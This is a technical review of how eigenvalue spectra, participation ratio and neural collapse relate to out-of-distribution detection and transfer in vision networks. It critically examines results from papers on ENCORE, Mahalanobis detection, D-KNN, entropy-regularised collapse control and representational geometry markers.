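The covariance matrix of p features has p eigenvalues. Each one is the variance of the features along one principal direction, and sorted from the largest, λ_1, to the smallest, λ_p, they form the spectrum. The participation ratio counts the directions in use:

PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 give a participation ratio of (4 + 1 + 1)² / (4² + 1² + 1²) = 36/18 = 2, so the features behave as if they used two directions equally. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is k.

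The spectral slope is the value of b in the line log λ_i = a + b·i that best fits the spectrum. A flat spectrum has a slope of 0. With a slope of −0.01, each eigenvalue is about 1% smaller than the one before it. Over 768 directions, the last eigenvalue is about 2,000 times smaller than the first, and the participation ratio is about 200.

Suppose a network with 512 features has collapsed perfectly on ten balanced classes. The ten centred class means form a simplex ETF, which spans nine dimensions and spreads their variance equally over them. The spectrum has nine equal eigenvalues and 503 zeros, so the participation ratio is 9. Unstructured features, with the same variance in every direction and no relation to the classes, have a participation ratio of 512 (about 507 when estimated from 50,000 images).

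The participation ratio rises quickly when collapse is slightly imperfect. The table shows this for the ideal network with equal within-class variance added in all 512 directions, given as a fraction of the between-class variance in each of the nine class directions.

| Within-class variance per direction | NC1 (original formula) | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.009 | 22 |
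| 0.1 | 0.09 | 228 |

The participation ratio is 25 times its ideal value, even though an NC1 of 0.09 suggests fairly strong collapse. The participation ratio counts all 512 directions, but the original NC1 formula leaves out 503 of them.

The slope of the eigenvalue spectrum of the within-class covariance Σ_W describes the shape of the clusters but not their size, so it does not measure collapse. Shrinking Σ_W by a factor of 10,000 lowers every log λ_i by the same amount and leaves the slope unchanged.

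### 1,000 classes in 768 dimensions

With 768 features, ViT-B and DeiT-B cannot form a simplex ETF for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but their class means can still spread out evenly by forming a tight frame, a set of vectors whose squared projections add up to the same total in every direction. If the centred class means have length ℓ, the eigenvalues of the between-class covariance Σ_B sum to ℓ², so in a tight frame each of the 768 eigenvalues is ℓ²/768.

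Such a network can be perfectly collapsed, with every training image at its class mean, and have a participation ratio of 768, the same as unstructured features in 768 dimensions. Rescaling the features makes the two spectra identical.

| Network and data | Features | PR under ideal collapse | PR of unstructured features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 512 | 9 | 512 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 512 | 512 | 512 |
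| ViT-B or DeiT-B, ImageNet | 768 | 768 | 768 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2,048 | 999 | 2,048 |

To distinguish collapse from a lack of structure, we have to split the total covariance into a within-class part, Σ_W, and a between-class part, Σ_B. In the collapsed network, Σ_W is zero and all the variance is between classes. When features are unstructured, nearly all the variance is within classes, because the class means differ only by chance. With about 1,300 images per class, the trace of Σ_B is then about 1,300 times smaller than that of Σ_W.

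A ResNet-50 has enough feature dimensions for a simplex ETF, so its total spectrum is more informative. Ideal collapse gives 999 equal eigenvalues and 1,049 zeros. But a participation ratio near 999 does not prove collapse, even here. A spectrum that declines steadily over all 2,048 directions with a slope of −0.002 has a participation ratio of about 970, and its features need not form clusters.

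The flat spectrum also matters for NECO, whose ratio depends on the leading principal components. If all 768 eigenvalues are equal, no components lead, so the choice of which to keep is arbitrary. Any 384 of them would contain, on average, half the squared length of the class means and half that of a randomly oriented vector, so the ratio could not separate the two.

On the ViT, however, this ratio alone detected OOD images well, so the ViT's features can't have had a perfectly flat spectrum. If its features had collapsed, its class means must have varied more in some directions than in others. A flatter spectrum in the DeiT could explain the ratio's poor result there, but confirming this would require comparing the two networks' eigenvalues.

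### ENCORE on four networks

*ENCORE*, a detector from the MENTIS laboratory at Northeastern University, uses the same ratio in a different way. For an image with features h, the algorithm in the *Supplementary materials for ENCORE* computes

κ = exp(γ‖Ph‖/‖h‖) and score = log Σ exp(κ cos θ_c)

where P projects onto the leading principal components, γ is a constant, θ_c is the angle between h and the weight vector of class c, and the sum runs over all classes. Using the cosine removes the effect of feature length. The factor κ then enlarges the cosines of images that lie mostly in the familiar directions.

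Suppose the weight vectors of ten classes form a simplex ETF. A familiar image points along its class's weight vector, so its cosine is 1 with that class and −1/9 with each of the others. An unfamiliar image has a cosine of 0.5 with one class and −0.056 with each of the others, and its ratio is 0.5. If κ were 10 for both images, their scores would be 10.0 and 5.0. With γ = 2.3, κ is 10 for the familiar image but only 3.2 for the unfamiliar one, whose score falls to 2.5.

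The supplement supports the method with a proposition about the score gap between a familiar image at a small angle θ from its class's weight vector and an unfamiliar one that has the same small cosine ε with every class. It says that the gap is *at most*

κ(1 − θ²/2 − ε) − log C

The inequality in the proof is reversed, so the proposition's expression is a lower bound on the gap, not an upper bound. The familiar image's score includes the terms for the other classes, which can only raise it. With κ = 10, ten classes and θ = ε = 0, the expression gives 7.697 and the exact gap is slightly larger. An upper bound would not guarantee any separation, but the corrected proposition supports the method because the guaranteed gap grows with κ. With 1,000 classes, log C is 6.9, so κ must be above 6.9 for the bound to guarantee any separation.

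The supplement compares ENCORE with about a dozen other detectors on four networks. The table gives ENCORE's AUROC for OOD images that resemble the training data (near) and for those that do not (far), beside the best result from any other detector.

| Network | Training classes | Near: ENCORE | Near: best other | Far: ENCORE | Far: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 91.2 | 90.5 | 94.6 | 94.1 |
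| RepVGG-A2 | 10 | 90.8 | 90.7 | 92.9 | 92.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Small | 1,000 | 77.7 | 78.7 | 90.7 | 92.2 |
| ViT-Huge | 1,000 | 89.5 | 89.0 | 96.9 | 96.7 |

RepVGG and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks. ENCORE's leads are small, and with the ConvNeXt other detectors did better on some measures. The abstract reports gains of 1.37% on CIFAR-10 and 1.07% on ImageNet. The first figure matches ENCORE's lead in FPR95 on far OOD images with the ResNet-18. The second matches its lead in FPR95 on near OOD images with the ConvNeXt, where its AUROC was a point below the best.

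The supplement's tables contain no eigenvalue spectra, so they cannot show whether networks with flatter spectra separate OOD images worse. They do allow a rougher comparison, based on whether each network has enough feature dimensions for a simplex ETF. The two CIFAR-10 networks, which need only nine, and the ViT-Huge, which has 1,280, have enough. The ConvNeXt-Small, which has 768, does not, and it is the only one of the four on which another detector had a higher AUROC than ENCORE. The *ENCORE* slides state that the results depend on how well a network agrees with collapse theory, which is consistent with this pattern.

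Four networks are too few to establish this, though. A feature space wide enough to hold a simplex ETF also does not show that the network formed one. Even with a detector that uses only the highest class probability, the ViT-Huge had an AUROC of 93.3 on far-OOD images, compared with 83.1 for the ConvNeXt. PyTorch's ViT-Huge weights, which the supplement used, were pre-trained on billions of Instagram images, so feature width is only one of several possible reasons for the gap.

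### Within-class spectra in 22 transformers

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) measured eigenvalue spectra and OOD detection on the same 22 pre-trained transformers, using ImageNet as the in-distribution data and five OOD datasets. The models included ViT, DeiT3, BEiTv2, EVA-02, MAE, DINOv2 and CLIP. The paper was first titled *Dissecting Mahalanobis* and later revised as *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*.

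Their detector was the Mahalanobis distance. If μ_k is the mean of class k, and u_i and λ_i are the principal directions and eigenvalues of Σ_W, the distance of a feature vector z from the class is

Σ (u_iᵀ(z − μ_k))² / λ_i

and the score uses the nearest class. Dividing by λ_i makes deviations in low-variance directions count for much more. A deviation of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the distance in a direction with variance 1, but 100 in a direction with variance 0.0001.

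The average FPR95 ranged from 25.3% for a ViT-Large to 56.5% for an EVA-02 model. Accuracy did not explain the differences. The largest DeiT3 was two points more accurate than the ViT-Large (85.7% and 83.6%), but its FPR95 was 11 points higher.

Pre-training made a large difference within a single architecture. The table shows the average FPR95 in per cent for three ViT-B/16 models. The relative distance subtracts an image's Mahalanobis distance to the global mean, computed with the total covariance, so that the image is not scored as unfamiliar merely because it is far from ImageNet's centre.

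| Training data of the ViT-B/16 | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 45.7 | 45.0 |
| ImageNet-21k | 53.2 | 39.8 |
| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 35.7 | 37.6 |

All three models have 768 features and the same layers, so the argument about feature width cannot explain why their results differ.

Janiak and colleagues then dropped principal directions to see which ones the detector needs. For the ViT trained only on ImageNet-21k, FPR95 was lowest when they kept only the half of the directions with the smallest variance. Most of what distinguished the OOD images from ImageNet in this model was therefore in directions that a method based on leading components would discard. For other networks, the detector needed nearly the whole spectrum, and for some it needed only a few directions.

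A large average gap between in-distribution and OOD images along the principal directions did not guarantee good detection either. A BEiTv2 model fine-tuned on ImageNet had a larger gap than one fine-tuned on ImageNet-21k, but detected OOD images no better. FPR95 depends on how much the two sets of scores overlap near the threshold, and a few OOD images with extreme scores can raise the average gap without reducing that overlap.

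### Local dimension times slope

No single spectral measure predicted the Mahalanobis results well, so Janiak and colleagues combined the slope of Σ_W with the local intrinsic dimension (LID), which estimates how many directions the features vary in near a given point. If r_j is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate from k neighbours is

LID = −1 / (average of log(r_j/r_k) over the k neighbours)

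The estimate is close to m when points fill m dimensions evenly, because the number of neighbours within a radius r then grows like r^m. This makes r_j/r_k about (j/k)^(1/m), and the logarithm of that ratio averages about −1/m.

They multiplied the average LID by the absolute value of the slope. Networks with a smaller product tended to have a lower FPR95, with rank correlations of 0.85 for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, 0.72 for the relative distance and 0.74 for a version that ignores the classes. At a given LID, networks with a flatter within-class spectrum therefore tended to do better, the opposite of what we would expect if flat spectra hurt detection.

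Janiak and colleagues' explanation does not fit this result. They argue that LID and slope compensate for each other, so that features with a lower LID need a steeper slope. A network with a low LID and a shallow slope should then detect OOD images badly, but that combination has the smallest product, which their correlation associates with the best detection. They also describe a steep slope as a sign of tight clusters, although the slope does not depend on the clusters' size.

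The correlation is probably somewhat too high as well. Janiak and colleagues defined ten spectral measures for each of three covariance matrices, plus two measures of dimension, and turned to the product after the single measures fell short. With so many candidates, some combination will fit a few dozen networks well by chance.

Across networks, a small product goes with good detection, but this relationship often reversed when Janiak and colleagues changed the geometry of a single network. They rescaled each feature vector z to z/‖z‖^β, which leaves the features unchanged at β = 0 and gives them all length 1 at β = 1. As β went from −2 to 2, the product usually rose and then fell, and their rule for choosing β picks the peak. In some networks, including ViTs, the product fell and then rose, and the rule picks the lowest point. They acknowledge that the relationship across networks need not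 hold for changes within one.

The rule also adds little in practice. Averaged over 21 networks, the FPR95 was 40.4% with the original features, 37.6% with all features scaled to length 1 and 37.2% with the chosen β. Nearly all the improvement came from scaling the features to length 1, which needs no information about the spectrum.

Janiak and colleagues tested only transformers, so none of these correlations has support in convolutional networks.

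### Unfamiliar images hidden by a steep spectrum

A steep spectrum can make OOD images harder to detect if the detector does not rescale the feature directions. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied this in convolutional networks with a nearest-neighbour detector (KNN), which scores an image by the distance from its features to those of its k-th nearest training image.

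Suppose an in-distribution image is typically 0.5 away from its nearest training images, almost entirely along the directions that separate the classes. An OOD image is also 0.5 away along those directions, but it deviates by 0.3 in another direction where training images vary by only 0.01. Its total distance is √(0.5² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.58, only slightly more than normal, although the deviation is 30 times the usual variation in that direction.

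Peng and colleagues measured how steep the spectrum is by dividing the variance in the first d principal components by the variance in the rest. In a Wide ResNet, this ratio was 28 on CIFAR-10 and 490 on CIFAR-100, so the first d components held 96.6% and 99.8% of the variance. The two ratios are not directly comparable because d differs between the datasets. Peng and colleagues also report that their detector keeps 95% of the variance on CIFAR-100, which would give a ratio of about 19, so the ratio of 490 must come from a larger d than the detector uses.

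Their detector, D-KNN, splits the features into the first d components and the rest, and computes a nearest-neighbour distance in each part. It then standardises each distance using the mean and standard deviation of the training images' distances, so that both parts are on the same scale, and averages the two. In the example, the deviation of 0.3 would dominate the second part.

The table shows FPR95 in per cent for networks trained on CIFAR-100. The energy score serves as a comparison that does not use distances.

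| Network | OOD data | KNN | D-KNN | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | MNIST | 31.3 | 2.3 | 0.01 |
| Wide ResNet | average of 7 datasets | 36.8 | 26.7 | 50.6 |
| DenseNet-101 | MNIST | 1.6 | 5.5 | 62.9 |
| DenseNet-101 | average of 7 datasets | 23.4 | 17.6 | 68.3 |
| ResNet-18 | MNIST | 83.5 | 54.9 | 19.1 |
| ResNet-18 | average of 7 datasets | 68.5 | 62.3 | 61.1 |

D-KNN improved on KNN on average in all three networks, which supports the claim that low-variance directions contain useful signal. Peng and colleagues' most striking result, the drop from 31.3% to 2.3% on handwritten digits, is less impressive than it looks because the energy score already detected the digits almost perfectly in the same network. The benefit on digits also depends on the network, since in the DenseNet plain KNN detected them well and D-KNN did worse.

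On corrupted images the gains were smaller. For Gaussian noise, splitting the spectrum raised the AUROC by 1.5 points, from 93.4 with plain KNN to 94.9. The abstract's larger gain, from 79.7 to 94.9, is measured against a baseline that uses the highest class probability as its score. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, D-KNN reduced the average FPR95 from 57.1% to 54.6%, but the older detector ReAct, which caps unusually large feature values, reached 53.6%.

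Peng and colleagues offer a proof that detection becomes perfect as the spread of the training images' scores shrinks to zero. It assumes that OOD images stay farther away than familiar images, on average, by a fixed amount. Collapse may not leave such a gap. Haas and colleagues saw the features of house numbers also move onto the class means of a CIFAR-10 network. The proof also limits only how often a familiar image scores above the threshold. Limiting how many OOD images score below it would require an assumption about how much their scores vary.

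*Beyond the Class Subspace* describes a case in which the signal may be too weak for any rescaling to recover. When a network is trained on images from a single domain, such as one kind of medical scan, the labels distinguish only between classes. Training therefore compresses the features into a few class directions and suppresses the directions that would reveal a change of domain. The paper calls this domain-sensitivity collapse and argues that it makes detectors based on distances or class scores insensitive to such changes.

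Its remedy changes training rather than detection. The network learns to reproduce the part of a frozen teacher's features that remains after suppressing the class information. The teacher, DINOv2, was trained on images from many domains.

In Peng and colleagues' Wide ResNet, the features still contained the information about digits, and reweighting their directions was enough to use it. If training has removed the information, an OOD image has nearly the same features as a familiar one in every direction, and no detector that uses only the features can separate them. The spectrum of the training features can look equally steep in both cases, because it does not show where OOD images lie in feature space.

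### Spectra of the weights

Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, tested whether a spectral measure can predict how much a network's accuracy will drop on shifted data before anyone has collected such data. They computed the measure from the weight matrices instead of the features, so it needs no images. The drop in accuracy measures OOD generalisation rather than OOD detection.

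They sorted 116 models from seven fields, including language, proteins and vision, into 15 groups by architecture and pre-training method. Within each group, they selected the spectral measure that best ordered the models by accuracy drop. The average strength of the rank correlation was 0.82 within groups but 0.25 when they pooled all 116 models. The vision groups are small.

| Vision group | Models | Selected measure | Correlation with accuracy drop |
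|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CLIP | 6 | Soft rank | +0.75 |
| ViT, DINO | 5 | Soft rank | +0.80 |
| ViT and DeiT, supervised | 7 | Soft rank | +0.71 |
| Swin, supervised | 8 | Soft rank | +0.89 |
| ResNet and ConvNeXt, supervised | 7 | Variation in stable rank | −0.83 |

The soft rank compares the largest eigenvalue of a weight matrix with the largest expected from a random matrix, and a high value means the weight matrix looks more random. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Like the participation ratio, it measures how many directions are in use. Singular values of 2, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 6/4 = 1.5.

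The transformers with a higher soft rank had a larger drop in accuracy, while the CNNs whose stable rank varied more from layer to layer had a smaller drop. Bae and colleagues describe this as a reversal between architecture families, but in the vision groups the two correlations use different measures. A reversal would require the same measure to correlate with the drop in opposite directions in CNNs and transformers.

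Selecting a measure separately for each group also makes high correlations more likely to arise by chance. With five models, a measure unrelated to the accuracy drop has a rank correlation of at least 0.8, positive or negative, 13% of the time. Bae and colleagues' results use seven measures. If all seven were unrelated to the outcome and to each other, at least one would reach 0.8 about 63% of the time. The measures overlap, so the true figure is lower, but a correlation of 0.80 from five DINO models is still weak evidence.

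A network's parameter count predicted the accuracy drop at least as well as the selected spectral measure in three of the five vision groups (the CLIP models, the supervised ViTs and the CNNs). In these groups, the measure may reflect little more than network size.

Bae and colleagues also changed the spectrum directly. In their theory, features spread over more directions lose more accuracy under shift, so they projected the features of 22 language models onto the 64 strongest directions. This narrowed the gap between accuracy on familiar and shifted data by 24%, but the models kept only 87.5% of their accuracy on familiar data. If accuracy on both kinds of data had fallen by the same proportion, the gap would have narrowed by 12.5%, so about half of the improvement could be a by-product of the overall loss of accuracy.

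Bae and colleagues compressed selected layers of 25 vision models in a similar way. Compressing the layers that the spectral measure marked as fragile narrowed the accuracy gap by 0.078 more than compressing randomly chosen layers. Compressing the layers it marked as least fragile also narrowed the gap more than random choice did, by 0.025, which we would not expect if the measure ranked the layers correctly. In the two models where they checked the features after repairing individual layers, the accuracy gap had narrowed but the stable rank of the features had risen, the opposite of what their theory requires.

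## Why collapse can help detection and harm transfer

Tightly clustered classes leave more of the feature space empty, which helps OOD detection because an unfamiliar image is more likely to land where no training image does. But a network tightens its clusters by shrinking the differences between images of the same class, which a new task may need. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, found both effects when they compared layers within a network. The pattern is much weaker in comparisons between whole networks, where NC1 hardly predicts detection and predicts transfer less reliably than the number of directions each class uses.

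### Comparing the layers of one network

Harun and colleagues trained their networks on ImageNet-100, which has 100 ImageNet classes and about 127,000 training images. They used eight other datasets as OOD data, including CIFAR-100 and collections of flowers, birds, aircraft and pets. For each dataset, they measured detection error as the FPR95 of the energy score, and transfer error as the share of images that a linear probe mislabels after training on the new classes.

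Across the layers of a VGG17, NC1 had a correlation of 0.77 with detection error and −0.60 with transfer error, measured on four of the OOD datasets. A low NC1 means strong collapse, so the more collapsed layers detected OOD images better and transferred worse. A ResNet18 showed the same pattern.

These correlations do not give the size of the effect, because Harun and colleagues rescaled the errors on each dataset so that the best layer scored 0 and the worst scored 1. A gap between 99.0% and 99.7% then counts as much as one between 48% and 98%. Two layers of their final VGG17 had these detection errors on aircraft and CIFAR-100, respectively. Depth also confounds the correlations, because NC1 usually falls from layer to layer and so will correlate with anything else that changes with depth.

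### Empty space and lost detail

A one-dimensional example shows how tight clusters make outliers easier to detect. Suppose two classes have means of +1 and −1, and OOD images are spread evenly between −2 and 2. A detector accepts an image if its distance to the nearest class mean is below a threshold, set to accept 95% of images from the two classes. If each class has a standard deviation of 0.4, the threshold is about 0.78 and the detector accepts 78% of the OOD images. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the threshold is about 0.2 and it accepts 20%.

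The example assumes that OOD images stay where they are while the classes contract. Haas and colleagues found that this assumption fails if a network is trained towards collapse for too long.

Contraction can remove information that a new task needs. Suppose a network that labels every dog "dog" has a feature direction along which breeds differ. The training task does not require telling breeds apart, so collapse shrinks the variation along this direction. If the variation shrinks to zero, no probe can recover the breeds, as in Hui and colleagues' superclass example. If it shrinks tenfold, along with any noise in the same direction, a linear probe can do as well as before by making its weight for that direction ten times larger. The harm therefore depends on whether the breed differences shrink more than the noise, and on whether the probe's training can reach such large weights. NC1 does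 not distinguish these cases, and it ignores the direction if the class means do not differ along it.

### Separate layers for the two tasks

Harun and colleagues used different layers for detection and transfer. Transfer uses the output of the encoder, which is an ordinary VGG, ResNet or ViT without its last layer. Detection uses the whole network, which consists of the encoder, a two-layer projector and then the classifier.

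To keep the encoder from collapsing, they maximise the differential entropy of its features, a measure of how spread out a continuous distribution is. It goes to minus infinity as the features contract to a few points. They estimate it from the distance between each image and its nearest neighbour in the batch, which adds this term to the loss:

−(α/N) Σ log min ‖z_n − z_i‖

z_n is the encoder's output for image n, scaled to length 1, and the minimum runs over the other images in the batch. N is the batch size and α is 0.05. A batch of 512 images from 100 classes has about five images per class, so once the classes start to cluster, an image's nearest neighbour usually belongs to its own class. The term pushes these pairs apart, which increases Σ_W and raises NC1. The logarithm makes the push stronger as two images get closer.

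However, features can have low entropy without collapsing. Features that lie exactly on a plane in three dimensions have an entropy of minus infinity, no matter how far apart the images are on that plane. The entropy term may therefore help by making the network use more directions. In a smaller experiment with ten ImageNet classes, raising α from 0 to 1 more than doubled the effective rank, a count of the directions in use. Average transfer error fell from 77.8% to 65.0%, while error on the ten training classes rose from 9.2% to 12.8%.

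The projector is meant to collapse. Harun and colleagues set its weights to a simplex ETF and never update them. For a square layer of width D, the weight matrix is

√(D/(D − 1)) (I − 11ᵀ/D)

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a vector of ones. Multiplying a vector by it subtracts the average entry from every entry and then rescales, so (3, 4, 8) becomes 1.22 × (−2, −1, 3). This removes one direction and otherwise preserves relative distances, so the matrix cannot pull the images of a class together by itself. The collapse has to come from the step between the two layers that sets negative entries to zero, from L2 normalisation at the projector's output, and from the encoder, which learns through the frozen layers.

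### Does more collapse mean better detection?

Harun and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time in a VGG17, producing ten versions. The table sorts them by the projector's NC1 and gives their errors in per cent, averaged over the eight OOD datasets.

| Change to the full method | Projector NC1 | Detection error | Encoder NC1 | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier also fixed to a simplex ETF | 0.09 | 69.5 | 3.79 | 57.4 |
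| No entropy term | 0.26 | 67.5 | 1.31 | 44.6 |
| Wider projector | 0.32 | 69.7 | 2.34 | 43.3 |
| Batch normalisation | 0.37 | 69.5 | 1.40 | 52.0 |
| One-layer projector | 0.38 | 87.4 | 1.67 | 45.4 |
| No change | 0.39 | 65.1 | 2.18 | 41.9 |
| Entropy term doubled | 0.43 | 65.9 | 2.86 | 42.6 |
| Squared error instead of cross-entropy | 0.47 | 71.8 | 2.27 | 59.6 |
| Trainable projector | 0.50 | 74.0 | 13.95 | 39.4 |
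| No L2 normalisation | 0.58 | 68.9 | 1.79 | not stated |

Some individual comparisons fit the theory. Freezing the projector lowered its NC1 from 0.50 to 0.39 and its detection error by 8.9 points, and L2 normalisation also lowered both. The entropy term raised the encoder's NC1 and lowered its transfer error by 2.7 points. Group normalisation, which rescales each image's features without using the rest of the batch, improved transfer more, by 10.1 points.

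Across all ten versions, though, the projector's NC1 is almost unrelated to detection error, with a rank correlation of 0.07. The most collapsed projector had an average detection error, and the full method had the lowest error with an average NC1. The one-layer projector was slightly more collapsed than the full method's, yet its detection error was 22 points higher. That error was also no better than its own encoder's (86.6%), even though the encoder's NC1 was more than four times as high. For transfer, the rank correlation between the encoder's NC1 and its error is −0.28, which has the expected sign but is weak for a sample of only nine networks.

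With a trainable projector, which could learn to compress, the encoder had an NC1 of 14 and the lowest transfer error in the table. With a frozen projector, the encoder's NC1 fell to 2.2. Freezing the projector therefore seems to push some of the compression back into the encoder and slightly raise transfer error.

### Results for VGG17, ResNet18 and ViT-Tiny

The next table compares ordinary networks with networks trained by the full method. It reports detection error and the corresponding NC1 for the layer before the classifier, and transfer error for the encoder.

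| Network | Error on ImageNet-100 | NC1 | Detection error | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 12.2 → 12.6 | 0.77 → 0.39 | 94.9 → 65.1 | 49.5 → 41.9 |
| ResNet18 | 15.4 → 16.1 | 1.11 → 0.34 | 97.4 → 69.7 | 49.4 → 47.7 |
| ViT-Tiny | 31.8 → 32.0 | 2.47 → 2.75 | 90.2 → 83.2 | 52.7 → 52.6 |

The gains in detection are large for the CNNs, but the energy score was no better than chance on the ordinary VGG17 and ResNet18 (random scoring gives an FPR95 of 95%). Harun and colleagues used no other detector, so a different score might have worked on those networks without any change to training.

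Detection also improved on the ViT-Tiny, but its NC1 rose, so stronger collapse cannot be the reason. More than half of the average gain came from CIFAR-100, where the error fell from 91.7% to 60.8%. The error rose by 3.4 points on pets and barely changed on aircraft and STL-10. Transfer did not improve on the ViT-Tiny.

Collapse is more consistently related to detection and transfer error when comparing layers within a network than when comparing networks. In all five architectures tested (VGG17, ResNet18, ResNet34, ViT-Tiny and ViT-Small), the projector had a lower NC1, a lower detection error and a higher transfer error than the encoder. In the ViT-Tiny, the projector had an NC1 of 2.75, a detection error of 83.2% and a transfer error of 63.5%, while the encoder had an NC1 of 5.8, a detection error of 90.9% and a transfer error of 52.6%. The ViT-Small's projector was much more collapsed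 than the ViT-Tiny's, with an NC1 of 0.82 against 2.75, but its detection error was only one percentage point lower.

### Geometry and transfer across trained networks

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, compared whole networks instead of layers to find measurements on familiar images that predict how well a network's features transfer to new classes. They trained ResNets, VGGs, MobileNet, EfficientNet-B0 and DenseNet-121 from scratch on CIFAR-10, using SGD or AdamW. For each combination of architecture and optimiser, they tried four learning rates, four weight decay strengths and three random seeds. All the networks reached over 99% training accuracy and between 88% and 95% test accuracy. They then trained a linear probe on the frozen penultimate features to classify images from CIFAR-100 or, in two settings,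 ImageNet.

Their main measure treats the features of each class as a cloud. Project the clouds onto N random directions and check whether a linear classifier can still separate them. The smallest N for which this works at least half the time is

N_crit = P · D / (Ψ (1 + R⁻²))

P is the number of classes. The effective radius R is a cloud's size relative to its centre's distance from the origin, and the effective dimension D is the effective number of directions in which the clouds spread. The effective utility Ψ lies between 0 and 1 and is low if the network has compressed the clouds without making them easier to separate. With two classes, D = 4, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.8, N_crit is 8/1.6 = 5. Halving D halves N_crit, so flatter clouds make the training classes easier to separate.

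For new classes the opposite held. Networks with a *lower* effective dimension and utility transferred worse. The table gives the range of correlations between each measure, computed on CIFAR-10 test images, and the probe's accuracy, as listed on Chou and colleagues' conference poster. (One sentence on the poster gives the opposite direction for effective dimension, but its own correlations and the paper contradict it.)

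| Measure | 11 settings with SGD | 5 settings with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 0.62 to 0.94 | 0.70 to 0.95 |
| Effective utility | 0.62 to 0.94 | 0.62 to 0.94 |
| Participation ratio within classes | 0.67 to 0.94 | 0.20 to 0.91 |
| NC1 | 0.07 to 0.89 | −0.50 to 0.41 |
| Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 | −0.96 to 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.76 |

With SGD, NC1 correlated positively with transfer performance in every setting, meaning that less collapsed networks tended to transfer better. In some settings, though, the correlation was close to zero. With AdamW, the correlation was negative for the VGG19, the MobileNet and the DenseNet, so more collapsed networks tended to transfer better. Test accuracy could not replace NC1 as a predictor of transfer, because among VGG19s trained with SGD, the most accurate networks on CIFAR-10 were the worst on CIFAR-100.

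Chou and colleagues point out that untrained networks have very high effective dimension but transfer poorly, so the relationship between effective dimension and transfer applies only to networks with similar accuracy on their training classes. It also does not extend to corrupted images of the same classes, where test accuracy was the best predictor, though not a dependable one.

### Choosing between pre-trained networks

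They then applied the finding to 20 architectures from PyTorch's library, each with an older set of ImageNet weights and a newer set that is more accurate on ImageNet. For each architecture, a rule picked the weights with the higher effective dimension and utility, or neither if the two measures did not clearly agree. Chou and colleagues compared its picks with linear probes on nine datasets and report that it was right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Picking the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right 37% of the time.

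The 73% is less impressive than it looks, because always picking the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%. The rule picked the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures, and its seven extra successes all come from the other one, a Wide ResNet. Other markers, including NC1 and the participation ratio, scored between 62% and 76%, alone or in pairs.

The rule also worked much better for CNNs than for vision transformers. It was right in 80 of 99 comparisons for the 11 CNNs but in only 12 of 27 for the three ViTs, slightly worse than chance. The two sets of ViT weights differ in an unusual way, because the "older" set is a pre-trained network with only a new linear classifier on top, while the "newer" set comes from fine-tuning the whole network on ImageNet. Fine-tuning lowered the ViT-L's effective dimension from 9.6 to 6.5 but raised its probe accuracy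 on aircraft from 45.5% to 55.8%. With only three related models, we cannot tell whether ViTs in general break the rule or only this kind of fine-tuning does.

### Why layers and networks can give different answers

Harun and colleagues found that the more compressed layers of a network transfer worse, and Chou and colleagues found that networks with more compressed classes transfer worse. These results are consistent, but Chou and colleagues did not test OOD detection, so their results are not evidence for or against the claim that collapse can help detection.

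They differ on how useful NC1 is. It can correctly order the layers within every network by transfer performance and still fail to order the networks, as in two of the VGG17s. In both the full method and the version with a fixed classifier, the projector is more collapsed than the encoder and transfers worse. But the encoder with the fixed classifier is less collapsed than the encoder in the full method (NC1 of 3.8 against 2.2), and its transfer error is almost 16 points higher. Changing the classifier altered what the encoder learned as well as how tightly it clustered its features.

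The choice of measure probably matters too. NC1 leaves out directions that do not separate the class means, and the differences among new classes could plausibly lie in those directions. Effective dimension and the within-class participation ratio include them, which may be why these measures predicted transfer more consistently.

### Probing earlier layers under shift

If compression in the last layers harms OOD generalisation, a classifier on an earlier layer should sometimes beat one on the penultimate layer. Uselis and Oh tested this in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization* (2025), using frozen networks and shifted versions of the training task rather than new classes. They trained a linear probe on every layer and used labelled shifted images to pick the best of the layers before the penultimate one.

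When the probes were also trained on many shifted images, the best earlier layer of a ResNet beat the penultimate layer by 16.8 points on coloured digits, 6.3 on CIFAR-10-C and 1.6 on CIFAR-100-C. For a ViT, the differences were 1.1, 1.3 and −0.2 points. The next table gives the probes' percentage accuracy at the last four layers.

| Layer | ResNet18, CIFAR-10-C | ResNet18, CIFAR-100-C | ViT, CIFAR-10-C | ViT, CIFAR-100-C |
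|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three before the penultimate | 74.6 | 30.4 | 73.5 | 42.0 |
| Two before | 75.7 | 42.7 | 75.2 | 41.8 |
| One before | 70.8 | 45.0 | 76.0 | 47.5 |
| Penultimate | 70.3 | 44.0 | 74.7 | 47.7 |

Earlier ResNet layers have more features, which could favour their probes. Uselis and Oh therefore reduced every layer to 512 dimensions, and the best earlier layer still beat the penultimate one by 4.7 points on CIFAR-10-C, down from 5.4. They also measured collapse in the ResNet18 with the CDNV and found it strongest in the penultimate layer, even on corrupted images. This fits the idea that collapse harms generalisation, but the least collapsed layer is not simply the best one, since the best layer differed between the two datasets.

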